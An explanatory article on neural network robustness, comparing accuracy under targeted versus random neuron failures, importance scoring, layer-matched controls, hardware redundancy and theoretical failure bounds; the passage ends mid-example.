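# Critical neurons and random failure: what the gap between the two accuracy curves shows

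## How neurons are ranked, failed and compared on two curves

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an answer through many small calculations, each done by a neuron, or unit. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse.

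An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list of classes. Its last layer has one neuron for each class, and it predicts the class whose neuron has the highest output. Classification accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. With ten equally common classes, a network with 10% accuracy does no better than blind guessing. Experiments on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, often report top-5 accuracy instead, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest outputs.

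Many image classifiers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the whole image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where in the image its pattern occurs. AlexNet, an early and well-known convolutional network, has eight layers and 60 million weights (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*).

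A network of that size could depend a little on all of its neurons or heavily on a few. To find out which, researchers damage neurons on purpose and measure the accuracy, a practice called ablation. They usually make neurons crash, which means that a neuron's output stays at zero whatever the image. Accuracy can fall at very different speeds depending on which neurons crash first. One curve shows accuracy as neurons crash in ranked order, and the other shows it as they crash in random order.

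### The procedure and the gap

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Train the network, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every neuron an importance score, using labelled images set aside for the purpose.
3. Rank the neurons from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Crash the top share f of the ranking and leave everything else running.
5. Measure accuracy on separate test images, with no retraining.
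6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for larger and larger f. The results form the targeted curve.
7. For the same values of f, crash neurons drawn at random. Do this several times and average the accuracies. The averages form the random curve.

Scoring neurons on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another prevents the ranking from being fitted to chance features of the test set. In *Neuron Shapley*, for instance, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) split ImageNet's validation images into two halves of 25,000, one for scoring and one for testing. Some experimenters also plot a curve for failing the least important neurons first. If the score ranks neurons well, that curve should lie above the random one.

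The gap at a given share of failed neurons is the vertical distance between the curves:

G(f) = A_random(f) − A_targeted(f)

Both curves start at the intact network's accuracy and end at chance when every neuron has crashed, so the gap is zero at f = 0 and f = 1. A small gap in between could mean either that most neurons are dispensable, so both curves stay high, or that all neurons are about equally important, so both curves fall together.

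A whole curve can also shrink to one number, the area under it:

AUC = ∫₀¹ A(f) df

On a grid of measured points, the area under a curve is the sum of the trapezoids beneath it. The random area minus the targeted area is the average gap over all f, but this single number doesn't show where along the axis the curves separate. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used the area under the random curve to compare 200 networks.

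For example, an invented network might have 1,000 neurons and 90% accuracy on ten classes. Ten of the neurons are critical, and losing any one of them drops accuracy to 10%. The other 990 make no difference. At f = 1%, crashing the top-ranked neurons reduces accuracy to 10%. Ten neurons drawn at random miss all the critical ones about 90% of the time, so the random curve averages 82% and the gap is 72 points. At f = 10%, a random draw hits at least one critical neuron about two times in three, so the random curve falls to 38% and the gap to 28 points. Because the gap changes this much within the same network, it means little unless f is also reported.

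The same example shows why one random draw is not enough. At f = 1%, nine draws in ten leave accuracy at 90% and the tenth ruins it, so no single draw lands near the average of 82%. Real networks behave similarly. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares targeted sets of neurons with the mean of 20 random sets of the same size. A few random sets included neurons the network depends on, and the spread kept growing with the number of draws, so the paper reports differences from the random mean in units of loss, without dividing by the spread. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed whole layers and used five random draws as its control. Some of the six-layer draws included critical early layers, and the results varied so widely that the mean is a weak guide.

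One can also compare the two curves at the same accuracy to see how many random failures do as much harm as a few targeted ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on four benchmarks reached zero only when random failures approached 10% of all neurons, while a much smaller targeted set caused a comparable collapse.

### Two simple importance scores

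The direct way to score neuron i is to crash it alone and record the accuracy lost:

s_i = A(all neurons) − A(all neurons except i)

Accuracy is a coarse ruler for so small an injury. On 1,000 images it moves in steps of a tenth of a point, and one missing neuron often changes no prediction at all. The loss, C, responds more finely, and with h_i for the neuron's output the score becomes

ΔC_i = C(h_i = 0) − C(h_i)

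Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) call the ranking by single removal the oracle in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. This ranking requires one run through the scoring images for every neuron. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 4,224 feature maps in its convolutional layers, so ranking them with 5,000 scoring images takes about 21 million image evaluations. Recomputing the ranking after each removal would multiply that by roughly two thousand over the whole experiment. Testing every subset of feature maps would take 2^4224 runs, which is infeasible.

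Some removals lower the loss, so an experimenter has to decide how to rank them. Molchanov and colleagues ranked feature maps by the signed change in loss and by its absolute size, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. Ranking by absolute size preserved more accuracy. Removals that lowered the loss individually were still large disturbances, and their effects accumulated.

The cheaper score estimates the effect of a crash without performing it. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, supplies ∂C/∂h_i, the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's output changes. Following a straight line of that slope from the present output down to zero gives

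C(h_i = 0) ≈ C(h_i) − h_i · ∂C/∂h_i

and the estimated size of the change is therefore

Θ_i = | h_i · ∂C/∂h_i |

The score is the activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss. For a feature map, Molchanov and colleagues average this product over all positions in the map, take the absolute value, and then average over images. They take the absolute value before averaging over images because the signed products tend to cancel across images in a well-trained network. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same derivation and notes that the formula matches SNIP, a score for individual weights, with activations in place of the weights.

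One forward and one backward pass per image score all neurons at once. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary evaluation, however many neurons the network has.

How closely the gradient score matches the oracle depends on the layer. Molchanov and colleagues measured the agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In VGG-16, retrained to recognise bird species, the correlation within layers averaged 0.73. Across the whole network it was only 0.14, because raw gradient scores run on different scales in different layers. Dividing each layer's scores by their overall magnitude raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73. Ranking a whole network by raw gradient scores therefore gives a nearly arbitrary order, which makes the targeted curve less reliable.

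A straight-line estimate can also be far off where the loss curves sharply. Suppose a two-class network's confidence in the right answer rests entirely on one neuron, whose output of 6 feeds a standard logistic loss. The loss is almost flat at that point, so the estimated increase from losing the neuron is only 0.015. If the neuron crashes, the network can only guess between the two classes, and the loss actually rises by 0.69, more than 40 times the estimate. Later methods reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points along a path. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied one of these methods and another score to language models. The two scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same examples, measured over whole components of the models.

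Neither single removal nor the gradient product accounts for combinations of neurons. If two neurons are exact duplicates and either one suffices, crashing one has no effect, so both receive a single-removal score of zero, even though crashing both may severely damage performance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, preferred to crash neurons cumulatively because single removals in a redundant network often have almost no visible effect. Shapley scores account for combinations by averaging a neuron's effect over many partly failed versions of the network, but they require more computation. Class selectivity ranks neurons by how strongly they favour one class and involves no removal.

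A targeted curve therefore depends on both the network and the score used to rank its neurons. A weak score ranks neurons almost at random, so the gap is small even if the network has a handful of critical neurons. For any given number of failed neurons, accuracy under the most damaging set is at or below every targeted curve.

### Choices that move the curves

The horizontal axis shows a share of neurons, and the meaning of that share depends on what counts as a neuron. Morcos and colleagues crashed single neurons in fully connected networks and whole feature maps in convolutional ones. Crashing a feature map removes a filter's output everywhere in the image, whereas crashing one position in the map leaves the filter working at all the others. The range is wider in language models, where Li and Subramani count between 234 and 1,188 units per model if a unit is an attention head or a whole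 block of neurons, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if it is a single neuron. One per cent of the units is a few large parts in the first case and thousands of single neurons in the second.

The curves also depend on which layers' neurons can fail. In their main comparison, Morcos and colleagues disabled neurons in all layers of a network for handwritten digits, but only in the last three layers of their larger image networks. They also found that damage to early layers reduces accuracy more, so a random curve limited to late layers probably shows a smaller loss of accuracy than one for the whole network would.

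A failed neuron's output can be set to zero, the simplest choice, or to its mean over a set of images, which carries no information about the particular image being processed. The evidence conflicts on which does more damage. Ghorbani and Zou fixed each filter at its mean to preserve the layer's average output, so that later layers receive inputs of about the usual size. Morcos and colleagues compared the two in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the mean significantly more damaging than zero. They used zero from then on. In a few of Amjad and colleagues' fully connected networks, the mean did slightly less damage than zero.

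A plausible reconciliation is that the harm depends on how unusual the replacement value is for the neuron. A ReLU neuron that is silent for most images usually outputs zero and may hardly ever output its mean. For a neuron that is always active, zero is the unusual value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that setting outputs to zero usually puts a network in a state that did not occur in training, unless layers were skipped at random during training. It favours resampling as the most principled option, which replaces a component's output with the one it gave on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds the option of a constant that the experimenter optimises. It also notes a problem with using the mean in text models. If only one prompt in the data is long enough to reach a given position, the mean at that position is that prompt's own value. Both curves must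 use the same replacement method. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-based experiments with the mean and reached the same conclusions, and more studies of the gap could make this check.

The biggest source of error in reading the targeted curve is the layer each neuron belongs to. If a ranking puts mostly early-layer neurons at the top, and early layers are fragile, the curve will drop quickly even if the score is useless for comparing neurons within those layers. Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons by mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's output reveals about the class. Crashing the lowest-ranked neurons first did more harm than crashing neurons at random, which seemed to imply that the informative neurons mattered least. But when training used dropout, a technique that switches off neurons at random, almost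 every first-layer neuron had lower mutual information than the second-layer neurons. The experiment was therefore removing the first layer, on which everything later depended. When they ranked each layer separately, neurons with higher mutual information were generally more important in networks with ReLU neurons. The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

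A layer-matched control deals with this. If the targeted set contains 30 neurons from layer one and 5 from layer two, each random draw takes 30 from layer one and 5 from layer two as well. With A_matched for the average accuracy under such draws, the gap splits into two parts:

G(f) = [A_random(f) − A_matched(f)] + [A_matched(f) − A_targeted(f)]

The left bracket is the part of the gap due to which layers contain the targeted neurons. The right bracket is the part due to the choice of neurons within those layers, and only this part supports a claim about critical neurons. Recent work on language models uses related controls. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* includes random draws from one type of module at a time. Li and Subramani match the number and type of components, and divide the resulting gap by the intact model's accuracy so that tasks of different difficulty can be compared.

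Li and Subramani also draw their random components only from outside the targeted set. In the invented network, this would keep the random curve at 90% when f = 10%, whereas drawing from all neurons gave 38%. Excluding the critical neurons measures the harm from losing ordinary neurons, while the random curve as defined above measures the effect of failures that are equally likely to hit any neuron.

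### The precedent in network science

Ablation has roots in neuroscience, where experimenters study a brain by damaging it (Morcos and Barrett, 2018, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*). The contrast between random and targeted loss became well known through the study of graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links, such as the Internet. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) simulated two kinds of graph, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had few links and a small number of hubs had very many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and tracked the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

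The order of removal made no substantial difference in the even graph. In the scale-free graph, randomly removing 5% of the nodes had no effect, but removing the 5% best connected doubled the path length. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the scale-free graph. Randomly removing 2.5% of its nodes left path lengths unchanged, but removing the 2.5% best connected more than tripled them. Later work also sums the damage over the whole course of removal. *Optimal resource allocation for network functionality* (Patron and Cohen, 2018) describes a robustness measure that integrates the size of the largest connected cluster as nodes are removed. This integral is the counterpart of the area under an accuracy curve.

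A gap between the two curves is not enough to show that a neural network has hubs, although the analogy with graphs suggests it. A hub has unusually many links, but every neuron in a fully connected layer has the same number, and the differences lie in the weights and in what the neurons compute. Accuracy also requires more than connectivity, because after a crash signals may still have a path from the image to the output and yet add up to the wrong label. Deleting a node can never enlarge the largest cluster of a graph, whereas crashing a neuron sometimes reduces the loss, as Molchanov and colleagues observed. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the graph results, acknowledges that robustness almost always has a dynamical side but studies only topology. In a neural network, robustness depends mostly on the dynamical side, meaning what the surviving neurons do with altered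 inputs.

### Three meanings of needed capacity

"How many neurons a network needs" can refer to three different quantities, and the curves from the procedure above show only one of them.

It measures what the trained network uses with its current weights. A curve can be reduced to one number, the spare capacity, which is the largest share of neurons that can fail while accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance. This number depends on the order of failure. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the invented network can lose no neurons in the targeted order, one on average at random, and 990 from the bottom of the ranking. All three figures are correct, but an engineer worried about faulty hardware wants the random one, and an engineer looking for neurons to delete wants the last.

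A network can often be cut further if it is retrained afterwards, because the surviving neurons can take over lost work. The minimum size with retraining therefore cannot exceed the minimum for current use, as long as the unretrained weights can be kept when retraining doesn't help. The difference can be considerable. After Molchanov and colleagues had pruned VGG-16 to about a quarter of its computation, five more rounds of training raised top-5 accuracy from 77.8% to 84.5%. But retraining doesn't always restore accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports image classifiers that lost the tenth of their neurons with the largest weights and stayed near chance after 20 rounds of retraining.

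The third size is the one a network needs when training starts from random weights, and it has no fixed relation to the other two. A small network may be able to represent a good solution that training from scratch fails to find, and training may also fail for reasons unrelated to size. On the bird dataset, which has about 6,000 training images, Molchanov and colleagues cite an accuracy of 10.9% for a convolutional network trained from scratch, against 72.2% for their VGG-16, which had first been trained on a much larger collection. The most likely cause is a shortage of images, which extra neurons would not fix. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers have removed more than 85% of the parameters of some trained networks with minimal loss of performance. Those weights were removed after the networks had been trained at full size, so the result doesn't show whether the smaller networks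 could have learned the task from scratch.

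## Critical against random neuron crashes in four image classifiers

Engineers who build image classifiers into cars, drones or spacecraft usually cannot retrain a network when its hardware develops a defect, so they need to know how many neurons it can lose with its current weights, and how much that number depends on which neurons fail. In *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2022) plotted accuracy under random and targeted neuron failures for four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two are ResNets, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The other two are DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The study counts each position in a feature map, and each node of a pooling or fully connected layer, as a neuron. This definition gives the smallest network,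 ResNet-20, 188,000 neurons and the largest, DenseNet-161, 926,000.

### Why one defect can silence many neurons

In the first digital neural chips, each processing element computed one neuron, so a defect in one element affected only that neuron. Ruospo and Sanchez (2021), in *On the Reliability Assessment of Artificial Neural Networks Running on AI-Oriented MPSoCs*, point out that current chips have far fewer elements than a network has neurons, and each element computes many neurons in turn. They studied a small digit classifier with 48,650 neurons on a chip with eight processing elements. The usual schedule assigns each element the same eighth of every layer except the last, so a permanent defect in one element can affect about 6,080 neurons.

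A faulty element affects the neurons that the schedule assigned to it, and the two curves are only rough guides to the resulting accuracy loss. If critical neurons are spread evenly across the eight elements, the loss should be near the random curve at f = 12.5%. If most of them are assigned to one element and that element fails, the loss should be closer to the targeted curve. In the digit classifier, they were spread unevenly. Ruospo and Sanchez measured each element's critical load by the variance of its neurons' importance scores, summed over the layers, and found 83 for the most heavily loaded element and 28 for the least. They then rearranged the schedule to even out the load.

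### Ranking by average output

Both studies score a neuron by the average size of its output over M images:

s_k = (1/M) · Σ_m |y_k(x_m)|

Here y_k(x_m) is the output of neuron k for image m, taken after the activation function. The ranking has three steps.

1. For each class, run only the images of that class, compute every neuron's score and sort the neurons. For CIFAR-10 this gives ten lists.
2. Run the images of all classes together and sort the neurons again. This gives one list for the whole network.
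3. Pool the neurons in the top t% of each class list. If a pooled neuron's highest class score exceeds its score in the network list, put the class score in its place. Then sort the network list once more.

Merging the lists keeps neurons that respond strongly to one class. A neuron that outputs 5 for every horse and 0 for everything else would average 0.5 over ten equally common classes, below a neuron that outputs 1 for every image. After merging, the horse neuron's score is 5. In the digit classifier, with t set to 5%, the pool contained 12.93% of all neurons. In a larger CIFAR-10 network with 361,046 neurons, it contained 35.93%, compared with the 50% that ten lists with no overlap would have given. The most active neurons thus differed more from class to class in the larger network.

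A crash changes a neuron's output by exactly |y_k|, so the score is the average size of that change. Unlike the gradient score of Molchanov and colleagues, it doesn't include how strongly the change affects the loss. A neuron whose large output has little effect on later layers will therefore rank too high. The score also doesn't correct for differences in output scale between layers, an omission that made the network-wide ranking by raw gradient scores almost useless.

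Ruospo and Sanchez list as advantages that their method needs no backpropagation and no labels. It needs no backpropagation, but the class lists require the class of every image. They also tested the ranking against an older one based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output value back through the layers and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions. In three networks, they crashed between 2% and 70% of the neurons from the top of each ranking. The merged list always gave the lower accuracy, and the older ranking took three to almost five times as long to compute. The ranking also needs few images. Ruospo (2022), in *Reliability and Security Assessment of Modern Embedded Devices*, found that using 20% of the validation images gave an order for ResNet-32 similar to the one from the whole test set.

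A stable order can still be wrong about importance, so the real test is what happens when the neurons crash.

### The two curves

Ruospo and colleagues crashed 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of each network's neurons and measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images without retraining. For the targeted curve, they crashed neurons in order from the top of the merged list. For the random curve, they drew from all neurons, including critical ones, and averaged ten draws at each point. Ten draws is few, but each is large enough that they should contain similar numbers of top-ranked neurons. At 1%, a draw from ResNet-20 contains 1,880 neurons, about 19 of which, give or take four, are in the top 1%. The draws should therefore give similar accuracies unless a few individual neurons have a large effect on their own.

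Accuracy fell sharply when the critical neurons crashed, and Ruospo and colleagues took this as their reason to protect those neurons. In the 2021 experiments, which used smaller networks, Ruospo and Sanchez crashed neurons from the top of one class's list and measured accuracy only on images of that class, with 1,000 random draws for comparison. In the digit classifier, crashing the top 0.5%, about 243 neurons, cut accuracy on the digit 1 from 99.33% to 54.54%. At 1.5%, accuracy was at or near zero for every digit. In the larger CIFAR-10 network, crashing the top 0.5% cut accuracy below 60% for every class, and crashing the top 1% cut it below 20% for every class except cars. Random crashes had almost no effect at 0.1% and 0.5% and lowered accuracy slightly at 1% and 1.5%.

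These gaps are probably wider than they would be on a whole test set, because the crashed neurons were the ones most active for the class being tested. Accuracy on one class can also fall to zero while overall accuracy falls only to chance, since a ruined network that labels every image "cat" scores 0% on nine classes and 100% on the tenth.

### Crashing the least important neurons first

Ruospo and colleagues also removed neurons from the bottom of the list. DenseNet-161 kept the same accuracy with up to 15% of its neurons removed (about 139,000), while ResNet-20 did so only up to 5% (about 9,400). They conclude that deeper networks have a larger share of dispensable neurons.

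The trend fits the idea that large networks have more spare capacity, but four networks are too few to isolate the cause. DenseNet-161 differs from ResNet-20 in depth and in how its layers connect, and it has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. The bottom of the list also contains neurons whose average output is zero. If a neuron's average absolute output is exactly zero, it output zero on every scoring image, and crashing it could not have changed any of those predictions. Part of the 15% may therefore be inactive positions, such as those where a filter's pattern never occurs. Removing such a position saves computation, but the filter's weights stay in memory because the other positions still use them. A network that can lose 15% of its neurons may therefore still need more than 85% of its weights.

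### Protecting the critical neurons

Triple modular redundancy is a standard protection against hardware faults. The system computes the same value three times, and a voter passes on the value that at least two copies agree on. According to Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, tripling everything takes 200% more hardware resources. Ruospo and colleagues tripled only the top 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the neurons and deleted an equal share of the lowest-ranked ones to offset the added hardware. If all three copies of a neuron disagree, their voter silences the neuron, because a missing value usually does less harm than a wildly wrong one.

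The costs at 5% were as follows.

| Network | Parameters | Neurons | Extra memory | Change in multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 270,000 | 188,000 | 22.56% | +0.12% |
| ResNet-32 | 464,000 | 303,000 | 15.45% | −0.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,000 | 578,000 | 0.04% | −0.87% |
| DenseNet-161 | 26,483,000 | 926,000 | 0.01% | −0.76% |

Computation fell in three networks because some neurons need many more multiplications than others. A convolutional neuron needs one multiplication for each weight in its filter, and the number of weights is the number of input channels times the filter's height and width. A neuron in the first layer of DenseNet-161, with three colour channels and a 3 × 3 filter, needs 27 multiplications. With 2,064 input channels and the same filter size, it would need 18,576. Tripling a first-layer neuron adds 54 multiplications, so deleting one neuron in the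 deepest layers saves as many multiplications as protecting 344 neurons in the first layer adds.

With protection in place, Ruospo and colleagues again crashed neurons from the top of the list. Accuracy stayed level until the crashes went beyond the protected share, because the voter cancels every crash within it. Accuracy then declined slowly, most gently with 5% protected, and DenseNet-161 remained above 80% with 8% of its neurons crashed. With 5% protected and 8% crashed, only the neurons ranked between 5% and 8% were actually silenced. Losing them did limited damage, so the most harmful crashes were concentrated at the very top of the list.

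The protection works only if a fault affects just one of a neuron's three copies. A defective processing element that computes all three would produce three identical errors, and the voter would accept them. The copies therefore have to run on different elements, which again raises the scheduling problem that Ruospo and Sanchez set out to solve.

### How much of the gap belongs to the layer

The random crashes hit every layer in proportion to its number of neurons, whereas the critical neurons came mainly from early layers. In DenseNet-161, protecting the top 5% added computation only in the first layer, so the targeted curve up to f = 5% seems to reflect growing damage to that layer alone. In the two ResNets, the critical neurons were mostly in layers with few input channels, though some were in deeper layers.

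A layer-matched control for DenseNet-161 would crash about 46,000 randomly chosen first-layer neurons. If accuracy then fell as far as it did on the targeted curve, the ranking would have identified a critical layer but no critical neurons within it. Ruospo and colleagues report no such control, so we can't tell how much of their gap comes from the layer and how much from the neurons chosen within it. The slow decline after the protected 5% doesn't separate the two effects either, because it would favour the ranking if the next neurons on the list were also in the first layer, and the layer explanation if they were in later layers.

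Evidence on whether early layers are generally fragile is mixed. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which disturbing the weights of lower convolutional layers did more harm than disturbing those of higher ones. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports tests of random faults in one part of a network at a time, for a small digit classifier and for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The two networks showed no consistent pattern of sensitive parts, so the size of the layer effect has to be measured in each network.

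Clustering within layers could also widen the gap. One filter produces all the positions in a feature map, so their average outputs are probably similar, and the neurons at the top of the list may cover large areas of a few maps, whereas random crashes are scattered across every map. Later layers can often compensate for a crashed position by using the positions around it, but they can't do this for a missing map. A stricter control would match the number of crashed positions in each feature map as well as in each layer.

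The answer affects where engineers should add redundancy. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes an earlier design that uses fault injection to find the critical layers of two convolutional networks and triples only those layers. Tripling a whole layer is sensible if the layer accounts for most of the gap, but it wastes most of the added hardware if a small share of the layer's neurons does.

### Searching for single points of failure

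Cumulative crashes cannot show whether one failure alone can change an answer. Safety engineers call a component whose failure alone can do this a single point of failure. Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, adapted a check for such components in car software and named it Neurons' Criticality Analysis. They set all the weights of one filter, which they call a "neuron", to zero, recorded the effect, and restored the filter before moving on to the next.

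The paper's score for losing a filter depends on whether the predicted class changes. If the network still gives the right class, the score is the drop in confidence, which is negative when confidence rises. If the network switches to a wrong class with confidence p, the score is 1/(1 − p), capped at 2 once p reaches 0.5. Any score above 1 therefore means that losing the filter changed the predicted class.

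Diviš and Hrúz applied the analysis to four ImageNet classifiers, using 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes that the intact networks recognised with more than 80% confidence. VGG-16 had the lowest criticality. ResNet50V2 also scored low overall, with a peak in its early layers. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, both built for efficiency, had several filters with scores above 1. When Diviš and Hrúz masked the 20 most critical filters of each network, accuracy fell sharply only in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. MobileNetV2's accuracy was back to about 80% by roughly the 50th filter in the ranking, which suggests that they masked the filters one at a time rather than cumulatively.

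The most critical filters in the two efficient networks were in early projection layers, which compress many feature maps into a few. Each filter in such a layer carries a large share of the layer's output, so its importance may come more from the layer being narrow than from what the filter has learned. The contrast with VGG-16 fits the view that slimmer networks have less redundancy, although the architectures differ in many other ways. Diviš and Hrúz report no comparison with randomly chosen filters, and they ranked and tested the filters on the same images, which tends to exaggerate the harm from losing the top-ranked ones.

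### When faults corrupt values

A crash can change a neuron's output by no more than the size of that output, and theoretical bounds on crash damage also rely on this limit. A fault that corrupts a value can instead replace it with any number the hardware can store. Ruospo and colleagues made randomly chosen neurons in ResNet-32 emit arbitrary 32-bit values, and the protected versions tolerated more of these faults than the original. Protecting 5% of the neurons intercepts only about one random fault in twenty, so faults in that 5% probably caused far more than their share of the damage.

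The difference between chosen and random faults is largest for stored weights. Each weight is stored as a string of bits, and a fault can flip a bit. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

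Part of the difference comes from which bit is flipped. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step, while flipping the highest moves it by 128, half the available range. But about 12 of every 100 random flips hit a weight's highest bit, nearly as many flips as the whole attack used, and these hardly affected accuracy. The choice and combination of weights must therefore have mattered a great deal too.

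The gap also depends on the number format. Rakin and colleagues found that when ResNet-18 stores its weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight can ruin the network. That flip multiplies a typical weight by 2^128. Each weight has one such bit among its 32, so 100 random bit flips would have about a 96% chance of hitting at least one. Chosen faults would then have little advantage over random ones, even though the network and its task were the same.

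### Critical and random faults in recent studies

Soroush and colleagues flipped bits in the weights of AlexNet, tested on handwritten digits, and VGG-16, tested on CIFAR-10. They chose the weights at random, by size or by layer-wise relevance propagation. In both networks, accuracy fell most when they chose by relevance, less when they chose by size, and least when they chose at random, which is the same order the earlier studies found.

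Their random curve declined gradually although the weights were floating-point numbers. The bit they flipped may explain this apparent contradiction of Rakin and colleagues. Their published procedure flips bit 29, the second-highest exponent bit, which is already 1 in weights of ordinary size. Flipping it divides the weight by 2^64, leaving it almost zero. If the comparison used the same bit, the experiment was closer to crashing weights than to corrupting them. *TreeFI* (2026) also uses the fact that flips in one bit position affect stored values differently, and groups the values accordingly to reduce the number of faults a test needs.

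This experiment also has the layer problem. Relevance propagation keeps total relevance the same from layer to layer, so weights in small layers receive more on average. A single ranking of the whole network will therefore favour small layers, while random selection favours large ones. Soroush and colleagues criticise rankings by average output because a neuron's importance can change with the inputs, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of a weight from that of its layer either.

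They also protected the top 1% of AlexNet's weights by triplicating them. Accuracy fell by at most 2% when they chose those weights by relevance, but to below 30% when they chose them by size. They injected the faults into the weights that relevance had marked as critical, so choosing by relevance had a built-in advantage. Faults at random locations would be a fairer test of protection against ordinary hardware errors. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) uses such faults, averages the accuracy lost over repeated random trials, and seeks to minimise that average when dividing a network among devices.

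## What theory says about worst-case and average failure

A targeted curve shows accuracy only for the sets of neurons that its ranking picked. To be sure that no other set of the same size does more harm, an engineer must either test them all or prove a limit on the harm. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) describes a hypothetical satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation within ten years. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to lose those 50, and an engineer would have to test each one on every possible input.

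El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had already proved such a limit in *When Neurons Fail* (2017). They treat the network as a distributed system, which is a set of separate machines that exchange messages and can fail one at a time. The neurons are the machines, and their outputs are the messages. This model suits neuromorphic chips, on which each neuron is a separate physical circuit. It is less suited to the chips that Ruospo and Sanchez studied, because a single defect there can silence thousands of neurons together.

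A neuron in this model can crash, or it can keep running and send arbitrary values, which is called a Byzantine fault. If nothing limits those values, one Byzantine neuron with a nonzero output weight can change the network's output by any amount, so no network tolerates even one. If the hardware can't transmit anything larger than V, and correct outputs lie between 0 and 1, the fault changes what the neuron sends by at most V + 1. The crash bounds below then also hold for Byzantine neurons, with V + 1 in place of the largest normal output.

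### Over-provisioning as an error budget

The bounds assume that the network approximates some target function. The intact network's largest error is ε′, and the largest error the application can accept is ε. The slack between them, ε − ε′, measures the network's over-provisioning, which is how much error failures can add without pushing the total past ε. For example, if the intact network is never off by more than 0.03 and the task allows 0.08, the slack is 0.05.

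El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a network with no surplus tolerates no failures, since its designers could have left out any neuron whose loss changes nothing. The surplus is hard to measure directly as the number of neurons above the minimum, because finding the minimum requires knowing the target function, and a training set gives that function's values at only a finite number of points. Even if the function were known, the minimum would be hard to compute. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons for such a network is NP-hard, even when the network has a single input. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a practical time.

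The intact network's error, ε′, has a similar weakness, because nobody can measure it at inputs without a known answer. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoided this problem in tests on randomly generated networks by using each intact network as its own target. This makes ε′ zero, so the whole error comes from the crashes.

### The bound for a single layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Its output is a weighted sum of theirs:

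F_neu(x) = Σ_i w_i · y_i(x)

Each y_i lies between 0 and 1, as it does with a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function. If a set of neurons crashes, the output loses exactly their terms of the sum. No term is larger in size than w_m, the largest output weight in absolute value, so N_fail crashes move the output by at most N_fail · w_m. The intact network may already be wrong by ε′, and in the worst case the two errors add:

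|F(x) − F_fail(x)| ≤ ε′ + N_fail · w_m

The total stays within ε whenever

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

The bound holds for every input and every choice of crashed neurons, and an engineer can compute it without any test images.

The bound is also tight, meaning that no larger number is safe for all networks with the same ε, ε′ and w_m. Suppose that on some input the intact network's output is already too low by ε′, and that the crashed neurons all have weight w_m and output 1. Each crash then lowers the output by a further w_m, and the error reaches the limit exactly. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, but it can get arbitrarily close.) Most networks don't contain this combination and can lose more neurons than the bound guarantees.

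### One hundred neurons with the same average

Comparing two layers of 100 neurons shows the effect of the largest weight. In both layers, every neuron outputs 1, the output weights sum to 1, and the error budget ε − ε′ is 0.05. In the first layer, every weight is 0.01. The second has one weight of 0.2 and 99 of about 0.0081.

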